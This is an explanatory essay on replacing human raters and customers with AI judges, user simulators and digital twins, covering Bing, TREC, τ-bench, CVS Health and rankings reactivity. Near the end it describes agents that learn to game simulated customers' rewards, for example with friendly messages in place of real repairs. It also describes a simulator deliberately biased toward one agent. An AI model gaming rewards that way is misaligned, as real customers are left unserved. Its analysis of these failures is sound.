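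Much of the newer human work goes into *rubrics*, detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer who joined such a project. Hundreds of people invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took several hours. According to the feature, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics for work that no program can check.

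A rubric spreads the cost of an expert's time over many answers. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). If an attorney spends three hours on a rubric and an AI judge uses it to grade 10,000 answers during training, the attorney's time costs 12 cents per answer. But the attorney doesn't read those answers. If the rubric omits a filing deadline, none of the 10,000 grades will account for it, whereas an attorney reading even a few dozen answers would probably have noticed the omission.

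### How Bing replaced most of its raters' work

Microsoft's Bing relied for years on crowd workers to supply *relevance labels*, which record whether a web page is useful for a particular search. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues report in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2023) that since late 2022 Bing has used language models, together with expert human labelers, for most of its offline measurements.

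Crowd workers who rate search results have to guess what the searcher wanted. If people who type a company's name want its home page, but raters prefer articles about the company, more labels from the same raters won't correct the mismatch. So Microsoft collected judgments from the searchers themselves. Employees, contractors and members of the public marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of their own searches. These judgments produced about 2.5 million pairs of better and worse results, in about ten languages. Microsoft then tried different prompts for a language model and kept the one whose labels best matched the searchers' preferences.

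| Who labels | Accuracy against searchers' preferences | Time to get labels | Labels in a given time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | hours | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | hours to days | 1/15 | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | hours to days | 1/100 | 8 |
| GPT-4 with the best prompt | +28% | minutes to hours | 10 | 1/20 |

A model that labeled search results for Microsoft was more accurate than the company's own staff and 160 times cheaper. When engineers retrained parts of the search engine on the model's labels and changed nothing else, relevance improved by about as much as it normally did in six months. Microsoft reported these figures about its own product, and they give only relative accuracy, so a reader can't tell how often any of the labelers was right. Still, this is the strongest published case for replacing raters, since they were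 already a proxy for searchers and the model was a better one.

The result depended heavily on having the searchers' judgments. In a separate experiment on an old TREC collection, Thomas and colleagues reworded one prompt 42 times without changing its meaning. Agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, two groups of trained assessors had scored 0.52 in an earlier study. Nobody could have predicted the best prompt by reading them. Asking the model to imitate five raters, which might be expected to reduce errors, lowered agreement by 0.13 on average.

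Bing also kept some trained assessors, so it has delegated work to the model rather than replaced people entirely. Every week, the assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent work, and a team investigates any change in how often they disagree with it. Large changes are rare, and the team sides with the model as often as with the assessors. This shows that once a model is better than the raters, their disagreement no longer proves that it is wrong. To prove that, Microsoft needs judgments from the searchers themselves, and it has had to build harder sets of these as its models improved.

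### Can a model's labels stand for a person's?

Academic researchers have been more cautious than Microsoft. Faggioli and colleagues described a range of arrangements, from people judging alone, through models suggesting labels for people to accept or reject, to models judging alone. In their trial, a model's labels produced much the same ranking of search systems as human labels did. They still argued against abandoning human assessors, because search engines exist to serve people and a model's judgment of usefulness doesn't come from anyone who needed the information.

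*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a language model's labels can replace manual ones for comparing search systems. The study analyzed 77 submissions from 19 teams to a TREC competition in 2024. NIST's assessors labeled results for 27 topics entirely by hand, and a tool called UMBRELA, which copies Bing's method, labeled results for all 301 topics. The two resulting rankings of the submissions had a Kendall's τ (tau) of 0.89, which means they disagreed about which submission was better in 5.5 percent of pairs. The study also found no clear benefit from having people edit the model's labels.

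One of its coauthors, NIST's Ian Soboroff, had recently argued against this use of models in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024). He points out that judging relevance and searching are the same task, because both predict which documents a person would find relevant. If a model were an excellent judge, developers would use it as the search engine. When the model's judgments serve as the answer key, no system can score higher than the model itself. Suppose ten pages are relevant to a search, and the judge model recognizes eight of them but wrongly accepts two others. A system that finds exactly the ten relevant pages scores eight out of ten, while one that returns the ten pages the judge accepted, including its two mistakes, scores ten.

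Human answer keys also contain errors, which limit what a test can measure. Soboroff accepts that limit because the goal is to understand documents as well as people do. The judge may also be too slow or expensive to run on every search, which is a practical reason for developers not to use it as the search engine. Thomas and colleagues suggest viewing the labels as a way for a cheap model to learn from an expensive one. That works well as long as the expensive model's judgments are closer to searchers' own than the cheap model's are, and somebody has to check that with searchers.

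In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) responded to Upadhyay and colleagues using data from the same competition. A high overall τ is fairly easy to achieve when some systems are much worse than others. Among the 20 best systems, τ fell to 0.51, which means that human and model labels disagreed on which system was better in about 24 percent of pairs. This is a serious problem for developers, who usually want to know whether a new version beats an already good one. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because people judged only 27 topics.

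### When similar models compete and judge

*Circular judging* occurs when a model grades results that it, or a similar model, helped produce. Clarke's team entered a system in the 2024 competition to show the danger. The system gathered results from 15 ordinary search runs and had GPT-4o sort them using instructions like a judge's. It ranked fifth by the model's labels and 28th by people's.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They re-sorted each system's results using UMBRELA's labels and scored the new lists twice, once with those labels and once with human ones. Among the top 60 systems, τ fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, so seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

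The re-sorting improved the results as judged by humans, so the developers would have been right to use UMBRELA in their systems, but they could then no longer use it to test those systems. A chatbot company that trains on its AI judge's preferences likewise needs a different test before launch.

Bias can appear even when the competing model and the judge are different. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind used Gemini models to judge ranked lists. Some lists were produced by language models, and others were built from human labels, sometimes with deliberate errors added. On one collection, the best possible list scored 0.892 under human labels, and a list sorted by a Gemini model scored 0.747. When a larger Gemini model was the judge, the order reversed, with scores of 0.864 and 0.947. However, having a model rewrite the documents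 hardly changed the judge's scores.

A list built from human labels must win when those same labels are used to score it, so this result is also circular. The assessor could have been wrong in some of the cases where the model disagreed. The experiment shows that the choice of judge can decide which list wins. The case for trusting the human labels depends on whom the search engine is meant to serve.

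By 2026, researchers were also using model judges because they had too few people. Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track*, describe a competition to predict which of more than a thousand simulated expert models would best answer a question. They had planned for NIST assessors to label the models' answers, but the plan was not fully carried out. Instead, people supplied reference answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared the models' answers with them. Only 16 questions received a relevant answer from any model. Kanoulas also coauthored the cautious 2023 paper with Faggioli, so the change seems to reflect a shortage of assessors rather than a new view of the evidence.

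In another competition that year, assessors ran short of time and covered only 22 of 105 questions, as Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. Model labels again reproduced the overall ranking of systems well but were less reliable on individual questions. Models had also written the questions, by combining groups of related searches. In TREC's traditional procedure, the person who invents a topic judges the documents for it, but these questions didn't come from a person who wanted to know the answers.

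The direction of a model's labeling errors is also hard to predict. UMBRELA was more lenient than people in 2024. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, o3 was stricter on one collection and missed about a third of the pairs that an expert accepted. The study describes o3 as close to an additional annotator but not interchangeable with one, and uses human labels as the truth wherever it has enough of them.

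### Layoffs of generalists and demand for experts

In 2025, *Wired* reported that more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's Gemini and AI Overviews had been laid off in at least two rounds. Many worked through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company. According to Particle.news' summary of the reporting, *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*, internal documents indicated that GlobalLogic was using the raters' data to automate rating. At least two former contractors filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, alleging that the company had dismissed them for organizing and speaking up about conditions. The documents make automation a plausible reason for the layoffs, but they don't show that it was the main one.

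That September, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 of the "AI tutors" who labeled data for its chatbot Grok, according to a *Business Insider* report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*. In an internal email quoted in Gulf News' *Elon Musk's xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*, xAI said it no longer needed most generalist tutors and would concentrate on specialists, whose numbers it planned to increase tenfold. The email didn't mention automation. In June 2026, *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reported that the company had paused hiring specialists too, though better-known outlets don't seem to have confirmed this.

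Overall, AI companies are spending more on human judgment. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test AI models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 percent in a year. About 91 percent came from companies that build AI models. These figures come from a financial document that *The Information* obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarized in the Chinese-language article *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $400 million in six months. In November it raised money at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) argues that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models improve. Foody runs Mercor and has an interest in saying so, but the revenue suggests that customers agree for now.

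Despite the layoffs, companies still pay people to judge answers, but they rely less on ordinary raters' reactions and more on experts' standards. This makes sense for medicine or law, where most people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Experts are less useful for the long-winded chatbot, because an attorney has no special expertise in whether customers find an answer curt.

Some of the work that companies buy as human judgment may also come from a model. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several of the thousands of contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Nobody outside the company knows how common this is. If it is common, a company that tests its AI judge against new "human" labels may be comparing one model with another, and high agreement would be very weak evidence that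 the judge matches human judgment.

### What leaves with the raters

The clearest documented loss when models replace raters is that engineers can no longer ask the rater to explain a label. Thomas and colleagues found models better than crowd workers in every practical respect they considered, including cost, speed and reliability. Experts' one remaining advantage was that their labels were easier to debug. If an expert's labels look strange, an engineer can ask what the expert was thinking and may learn that the guidelines are unclear. A model can also produce an explanation, but it may not be the real reason for the label.

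The search studies show that model labels reproduce average results much better than they reproduce individual judgments. They don't show that a model's errors are in the unusual cases that an experienced rater would have caught, but this is a reasonable inference because a model has probably seen fewer examples of unusual cases.

Raters do complain about guidelines. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on U.S. data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the workers' problems. If instructions ask for answers that are both "helpful" and "brief", a rater may complain that the two conflict, but a model would usually choose one without reporting the problem. There seems to be no study of how often such complaints led a company to improve its guidelines, so nobody knows how much a company loses when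 the complaints stop.

In some projects, raters' complaints could not reach the client anyway. The writer in the Chinese feature never learned which company's AI she was training, because the managers referred only to "the client". The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor canceled it a few days later, so she could hardly have told the client that its rubric was missing something. An organization that keeps paying people to rate keeps getting their labels, but their other knowledge is useful only if it reaches someone who can change the system.

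The most speculative risk is losing people who would notice a change in what users want. In early 2020, for example, many people who searched for "corona" began to mean the virus instead of the beer. A rater who followed the news would have known this at once, but a model trained the year before would have kept approving pages about beer. Raters working from old guidelines can miss such changes too, and Bing's judgments from real searchers should reveal them without any raters. The risk is greater for a company that has neither raters nor judgments from searchers, because its model's labels will stay consistent and won't show that users now want something else.

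## Simulated users in place of customers and test participants

Besides raters, who judge answers, companies learn from customers who want refunds, volunteers who try prototypes, and shoppers who say which slogan they like. User simulators now provide some of this information. To replace a customer, a model has to explain a problem about as unclearly as customers do, react when something goes wrong, and stop when a customer would.

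Several research teams have compared simulated users with people, mostly paid participants rather than a company's own customers. There is less evidence about business decisions, and most of it comes from CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health insurance group, describing its own program.

### How developers build a simulated user

The simplest kind of simulated user is a *prompted persona*. A developer describes someone, such as a 62-year-old who ordered the wrong size of shoe and types in short sentences, and a language model writes that person's side of the conversation. This takes minutes and needs no data about real people. The model fills in whatever the description leaves out, such as how carefully the person reads, from what it learned about people in general. CVS Health's white paper *The Flight Simulator for Management* warns that models used naively drift toward an "average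 internet persona" with stereotyped, majority views.

A *digital twin* is built from a real person's answers instead of an invented description. The best-known twins come from a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. According to CVS Health, an AI interviewer talked to more than 1,000 American adults for two hours each about their lives and values, and the researchers used each transcript to set up a twin. The participants and their twins then took the same surveys, personality tests, economic games and experiments. The twins matched the participants' survey answers about 85 percent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers when they took the survey again. Park later cofounded Simile, which sells twins to businesses.

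Developers can also train a simulator on logs of real users. They reverse the roles used to train an ordinary chatbot, so the model learns to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. It should then pick up the typos and vagueness that a persona lacks. But logs contain only what people typed, and developers often have to guess what those people wanted. According to *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a user profile drawn from a conversation can mislead if the original assistant kept failing. The user probably sounded annoyed, so the profile may describe an annoyed person who keeps criticizing a new assistant even when it does everything right.

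Companies use all three kinds for testing, training and market research. In τ-bench (tau-bench), a widely used test, the simulator plays a customer with a goal such as changing a flight. An *agent*, an AI system that can take actions as well as talk, looks up the booking and changes it, and a program checks whether the final database is correct. For training, developers run many such conversations and reward the agent for the successful ones. In market research, simulated people answer surveys, compare slogans or click through a prototype.

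### Customers who are too easy to serve

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent's success rate changes when simulators replace people as customers. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators and the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent of the time.

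The conversations suggest why. People tended to open with something like a request for help with a return and a first name. Simulators often supplied the full name, email address, order number and date at once, so the agent had less to find out. When the agent made mistakes, people were more likely to accuse it of being ridiculous, while simulators politely tried something else. GPT-4o differed from people on all of these measures:

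| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers combined such measures into an index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores, of which four cover behavior, one covers how closely the agent's success rate matches its rate with people, and one covers how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. To score a behavior, they double the smaller of the two rates and divide by their sum, so GPT-4o gets 2 × 15.3/(15.3 + 49.0), or 48 out of 100, for politeness. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. More capable models didn't always simulate customers better. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and cheaper model, scored 74.7, while GPT-5.1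 scored 73.5.

Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behavior did worse, scoring from 46.9 to 67.2. One, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. These models were mostly small and had trouble following the task instructions, so their results are weak evidence of what a large model trained on good logs could do.

Simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did afterwards. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55 percent of the rating scale, although it rated task success slightly lower than people did. People considered successful 70.6 percent of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check marked as failures. People aren't always right about this, since a customer can't see the database and may leave satisfied with a refund that never went through.

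### Customers whom the simulator fits badly

An average can hide large errors for particular tasks and groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most age and language groups. Each person tried four of 18 shopping tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran each candidate five times with a simulated customer, then took three tasks from each level of success, from zero successful runs to five.

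This choice fixed the agent's average success with simulated customers at 50 percent. With American participants the average was 45.2 percent. Although the averages were close, the two rates differed by about 15 percentage points at a typical level of difficulty. People succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had always failed, and only 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. Luck probably explains some of the gap on the tasks that had always failed, because a task that works one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. It less easily explains the gap on the other tasks.

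How closely simulated results matched real ones also depended on how people spoke. The typical gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with the first group and 39.4 percent with the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the match was as poor for Indians as for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested only with the simulator would have no sign that its agent served some customers much worse than others.

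Changing the simulator also changed the results. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This difference of almost 9 points is about what a team might hope to gain from months of work on the agent.

Reading failed conversations with simulated customers could also mislead a team about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of the simulated failures but only 24 percent of the human ones. Most of the failures with people began when the customer misunderstood something or did only part of what the instructions asked. Customers often do this, and a good agent has to cope with it.

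Instructing simulators to act more like people has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that limiting a simulator's politeness improved its match to some groups that it had fitted badly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on everything they had learned and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviors moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Participants in both studies were also playing a role. They were paid to request an exchange but had no shoes to return. Actual customers, with their own money at stake, may be even less patient, so these comparisons could understate the problem.

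### A biased simulator that four tests missed

A company may want to test its simulator before relying on it, and several research groups have published sets of measures for doing so. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues checked whether four of these sets work. They used recordings of people working with agents on projects such as web apps and games, and had a simulated user replay each session with a new agent. Then they sabotaged the simulator in ten ways, for example by changing its goal, making it stop early or telling it to approve broken work. A useful set of measures should give the sabotaged simulator a lower score than the original.

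Of the tests, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the ten faults, and VISTA caught five. The behavioral part of the index from the 451-person study caught none, though it was developed on customer-service conversations, which are rather different.

All four failed to detect a simulator that favored one agent. It had been instructed to excuse that agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback, and this changed the agents' scores and ranking. Most of the measures test whether the simulated user writes like a person and keeps to the right goal, and a biased user can do both. Detecting the bias requires comparing how the same user treats different agents. The bias can also be unintentional, since a simulator that shares a base model with one of the agents may favor it, as in the circular judging of search systems.

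Some faults improved the scores. A group of simulated users who approved broken work almost always scored higher on VISTA's measures than the normal group. Stopping the simulator early also raised its realism scores on some measures, because the normal version talked for longer than people do.

The researchers' own set of measures caught all ten faults, but they had designed the faults too. The measures were also weak when only a small share of the conversations were biased. When the biased simulator produced every conversation with the favored agent, the best measure could tell the biased set from a normal one 99 percent of the time. That fell to 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the simulator produced only a tenth of those conversations.

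### How well a twin knows its person

Market researchers usually care more about opinions than about conversation, and twins should have an advantage there. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, which covers 19 studies and 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. They built each twin from one person's answers to 500 questions, which took almost two and a half hours to complete, and then asked the person and the twin the same new questions.

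The twins were 75 percent accurate, compared with 63 percent for answers picked at random. Accuracy here is 1 minus the error as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 4, the error is 2 out of a possible 6, so the twin is 67 percent accurate. Personas built from only 14 facts, such as age, income and religion, did about as well as the twins.

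The detailed answers did help the twins tell people apart, but the correlation between a twin's answers and its person's averaged only about 0.2. At that correlation, if answers follow a bell curve, the twins would correctly predict which of two people gave the higher answer about 56 percent of the time. A standard machine-learning program would need results from about 180 real participants in the same study to do as well, while the twins needed none. Their predictions, though weak, may therefore be useful for questions that nobody has asked before.

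Companies more often want to know what customers think on average, and the 500 answers made no difference to how accurately the twins predicted that. The twins' averages missed the human ones by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

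Similar results from an earlier study of the same panel look more impressive when the twins' accuracy is divided by people's consistency with themselves. The twins were 72 percent accurate, and people who answered the same questions twice matched themselves 82 percent of the time by the same measure, so the twins achieved 88 percent of human consistency. Yet they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested. Park's 85 percent is the same kind of ratio.

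Twins of shoppers also tend to match people on broad decisions but not on details. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had their twins do the same tasks. The twins' decisions to buy or not matched the people's with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that were predicted. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how many people bought something, because if 82 percent did, a twin that always bought would also get 0.9. Only about 2 percent of the pairs chose the same product. The same person might also choose differently a week later in a store with so many similar products, but a 2 percent match is still of little use to a company that wants to know which product will sell.

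### What simulation gets right

Simulations have so far been better at ranking options than at predicting exact values. In Park's study, effect sizes in the simulated experiments correlated above 0.9 with those in the human experiments. In the Colgate-Palmolive study of purchase intent, simulated shoppers ranked product ideas nearly as well as a small survey would. Peng and colleagues point out that the experiments in Park's study were already published, so their results may have been in the language model's training data. They also cite research in which models got the direction of many effects right but exaggerated their size. The exaggeration doesn't matter to a company that only wants to know which of two slogans is better.

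An error that affects all the options equally doesn't change their order. If the long-winded chatbot solves 60 percent of real users' problems and the brief one solves 65 percent, simulated users who are easier to help might add 10 points to both, and the team would still pick the right one. But if real users often misunderstand the short answers and simulated users never do, the brief chatbot might solve 55 percent of problems with real users and 75 percent in simulation, and the team would pick the wrong one. Whether simulation gets the order right therefore depends on how the options differ. It is safer for comparing two slogans than for comparing two agents when one of them relies on customers to explain themselves clearly.

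A test at a bank comes closer to showing a commercial benefit because it measured what customers did. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the test, which covered about 330,000 customers and compared the bank's usual messages with offers personalized with the help of twins. Response rates were higher with the personalized version for two kinds of financial offer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI, so some other way of personalizing the offers might have worked as well.

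### What CVS Health asked its twins

Investors expect a large market for simulated customers. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that Simile raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation in July 2026, less than six months after raising $100 million. Its clients include Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront, and its stated goal is to model all eight billion people on earth. Simile claims 85 to 99 percent accuracy. CVS Health gives a range of 85 to 95 percent for its own twins in *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (IT Brew, 2026). Its white paper gives the figure as "up to 95%", which is the best result rather than the typical one, and doesn't define what counts as agreement. CVS Health's venture arm has also invested in Simile, so CVS Health isn't a neutral customer.

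Even the number of twins changed as the story spread. Dina writes that CVS Health used 400,000 twins, but CVS Health (2026) says more than 400,000 people supplied the 2.9 million responses behind the program. IT Brew puts the number of twins at just over 100,000.

CVS Health has been unusually open about how it uses simulated users. The white paper and an interview with Sri Narasimhan, the executive in charge, on Becker's Health IT podcast describe several decisions involving them.

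| Decision | What the twins contributed | Reported check against real customers |
|---|---|---|
| How to help patients keep taking their medicine | Ranked trust in the pharmacy and correct handling first, then convenience; pointed to anxiety about refills | Matched known patterns; data from operations supported the refill finding |
| How to advertise a pet pharmacy | Four insights about owners, then a test of six concepts, all within three days | None reported |
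| Which ideas for prescription growth to study further | Combined about 50 past studies | The purpose was to choose questions for research with people |
| Where to invest against competitors | Compared how customers see CVS Health and its rivals | Used to choose pilots and experiments; no results reported |

The most interesting finding was about refills. Narasimhan expected the twins to produce worries about side effects, and they did, but they also produced a fear that a patient who started a medicine might not be able to get more of it. CVS Health then compared this finding with its operational data. Such data can show that patients drop out around the time of a refill, but it is harder to see how they could show that anxiety was the reason. The finding also made the company more confident in digital tools it was already building, and people are slow to question results that support their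 existing plans.

For the pet pharmacy, the twins' responses indicated that emotional advertising wasn't enough and that owners also wanted evidence that the pharmacy could get prescriptions from their vet. The advice is sensible, and a wrong answer would have done little harm. But the insights and the evaluations of the concepts built on them came from the same twins, so the evaluations did not independently test the insights.

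By CVS Health's own account, most of this is delegation rather than replacement. Its researchers regularly test the twins against company data and other studies, and they still use live studies to settle high-stakes questions. In the company's newsletter *Recognition, earned*, Narasimhan promises that it will never stop talking to real customers. But he also says on the podcast that the twins spare the company from narrow pilots and constant testing. Skipping a pilot saves money, but it also leaves the company with one fewer recent result to test the twins against.

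Other organizations rely less on simulated people. Wealthfront's head of user research, in a testimonial on Simile's website, says they help find topics for ongoing research, so a wrong lead wastes an interview or two. The polling company Gallup is testing Simile's method on simulated twins of about 1,000 members of its own panel. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, say the early results were close enough to justify continuing, but that Gallup won't use simulated answers in its published estimates. Gallup plans to measure how fast accuracy falls as questions move away from the original interviews and as the interviews get older. A company needs both measurements if it asks its twins about a product that didn't exist at the time of the interviews.

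### Why simulated customers are easy to believe

Only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans respond to a pollster's calls and texts, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, so 1,000 interviews may mean contacting between 50,000 and 200,000 people. Simulated customers, or digital twins, always answer, but each one is based on someone who agreed to an interview, so they still have a response problem that is easy to overlook.

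The twins also produce answers quickly. Narasimhan says that work which used to take eight weeks now takes 15 to 20 minutes. A manager who has to decide by Thursday can therefore consult the twins but not the customers, whose survey results would arrive a month after the decision. The twins can replace customers in such decisions without being trusted more, because they are available in time.

People get tired or annoyed during a long interview, and sometimes they tell the researcher that all six concepts are bad. Narasimhan counts simulated customers' lack of fatigue as a major advantage, and it is one for a researcher with many follow-up questions. But annoyance can be useful information, and a company will hear less about the ideas that irritate people if simulated customers are as reluctant to complain in market research as they were in the τ-bench conversations.

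A team can question simulated users again at almost no cost, so it can easily keep asking until it gets a convenient answer. Suppose a useless idea has a 20 percent chance of looking good each time a team asks about it, because of wording and luck. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one good result is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which new wordings of one question won't quite be. Ten human studies of eight weeks each would take a year and a half, and somebody would ask why the team kept repeating them. CVS Health is aware of the danger. Narasimhan says "you can lead the witness", and the company lets only trained researchers question the twins. That should prevent clumsy questions, but it won't stop a skilled researcher whose boss wants a particular answer.

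Twins also answer in words, whereas a reward model outputs only a score, such as 0.405. A twin has an age and a medical condition, and can produce a first-person explanation of why a customer like that would fear missing a refill. Narasimhan describes telling colleagues to "listen to these agentic twins", and adds that the validation work gives those colleagues more confidence. The white paper calls the simulations an amplification of the customer's voice, but they are valuable to CVS Health because they answer questions nobody has asked the customer, rather than repeating what the customer said.

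This matters most for people who are hard to reach, such as patients with weak immune systems or those ashamed of not taking their medicine. CVS Health says twins bring such groups into decisions that would otherwise ignore them, and a rough guess may be an improvement if the company would never have asked them. But the twins of these groups are also the hardest to check, because checking them requires answers from the real people. The mega-study's twins were less accurate for poorer and less educated participants, which is some reason to expect larger errors for hard-to-reach groups.

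CVS Health tells its researchers to investigate surprising results instead of assuming that the twins are wrong. OpenAI gave less consideration to its uneasy testers before it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The CVS Health rule works well if researchers investigate by going back to patients. If they only ask the twins more questions, the twins will probably generate a plausible explanation whether or not the result is right.

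### Training an agent on easy customers

When developers train an agent on simulated customers, the simulator's mistakes affect how the agent behaves with everyone, whereas a bad forecast about an advertisement affects only one campaign.

The chatbot company might train an agent to handle returns. The agent can act on the customer's first message or ask a question to confirm the order. Acting at once works if the message contains all the details, but otherwise the agent returns the wrong item. Asking always works, but the company takes off 0.1 points for the extra message because it wants short conversations. Simulated customers give all the details 95 percent of the time, and real customers do so 60 percent of the time.

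| Agent's habit | Average reward with simulated customers | Average reward with real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Ask first | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Training on the simulator teaches the agent to act at once instead of asking. If the company then tests the agent with the same simulator, it will see a success rate of 95 percent, while four in ten real customers have the wrong item returned. More training would only make the agent less likely to ask. This is overoptimization again, with the simulated customer as the proxy. It can happen without a mistake in the reward, since the agent did complete the simulated returns.

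An agent that seldom meets an angry customer in training also gets little practice at calming one down. If the reward includes the simulator's satisfaction rating, and the simulator accepts broken work with thanks, the agent may learn that a friendly message earns as much reward as a repair. It may also learn to expect the polite, complete sentences that simulators write, and do worse with customers who write differently. Seshadri and colleagues warn that systems optimized for simulated users could look robust in tests and still fail some groups disproportionately. Zhou, Sun and colleagues raise a similar concern. Neither team trained an agent to measure the effect, so its size in practice is uncertain.

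The term "Sim2Real gap" comes from robotics, where researchers have long had this problem. One remedy is to vary the simulation's lighting, friction and other conditions so much that the real world looks like one more variation. Developers could likewise train an agent on many simulators at once. This should help with errors that differ between simulators. Some of the 31 simulators expressed too much uncertainty, for example, and others too little. But as a group they were too polite and too wordy, so an agent trained on all of them would still have encountered very few customers who type "wrong size" and wait.

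## How people and products change to fit the measure

The people and products that an organization measures often change as a result, sometimes in ways that make the measure look more accurate. Sociologists use the term *reactivity* for changes in people or organizations caused by being measured. Reactivity differs from the bad habits an agent may learn from simulated customers, which leave the real customers unchanged. Ordinary checks can miss it, because a company that compares its preference model with its users will find good agreement whether the model learned what users wanted or users came to want what the model predicted.

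The most detailed evidence comes from American law schools and a Chicago options exchange. The evidence on AI comes from an audit of a public chatbot ranking, experiments that trained fairly small models on feedback from simulated users, and a few experiments with people.

### How a law school's rank made itself true

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking American graduate schools in 1990. According to Wendy Espeland's *Reverse Engineering and Emotional Attachments as Mechanisms Mediating the Effects of Quantification* (2016), the magazine's editors wanted to revive a mediocre brand by offering useful consumer information, not to improve education, and the staff who designed the rankings had no training in education or statistics. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Espeland and Michael Sauder used 136 interviews to study how the ranking affected law schools.

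The formula had four parts at the time.

| Part | Weight | What went into it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 40% | One survey of law school faculty and one of practicing lawyers |
| Selectivity | 25% | First-year students' college grades and admission test scores, and the share of applicants admitted |
| Placement | 20% | Employment at graduation and nine months later, and the share who passed the bar exam |
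| Faculty resources | 15% | Spending per student, student-faculty ratio, financial aid and library volumes |

The magazine added up the weighted parts and rescaled the totals so that the top school got 100. Many schools had nearly the same total, so a tiny change in one figure could move a school many places.

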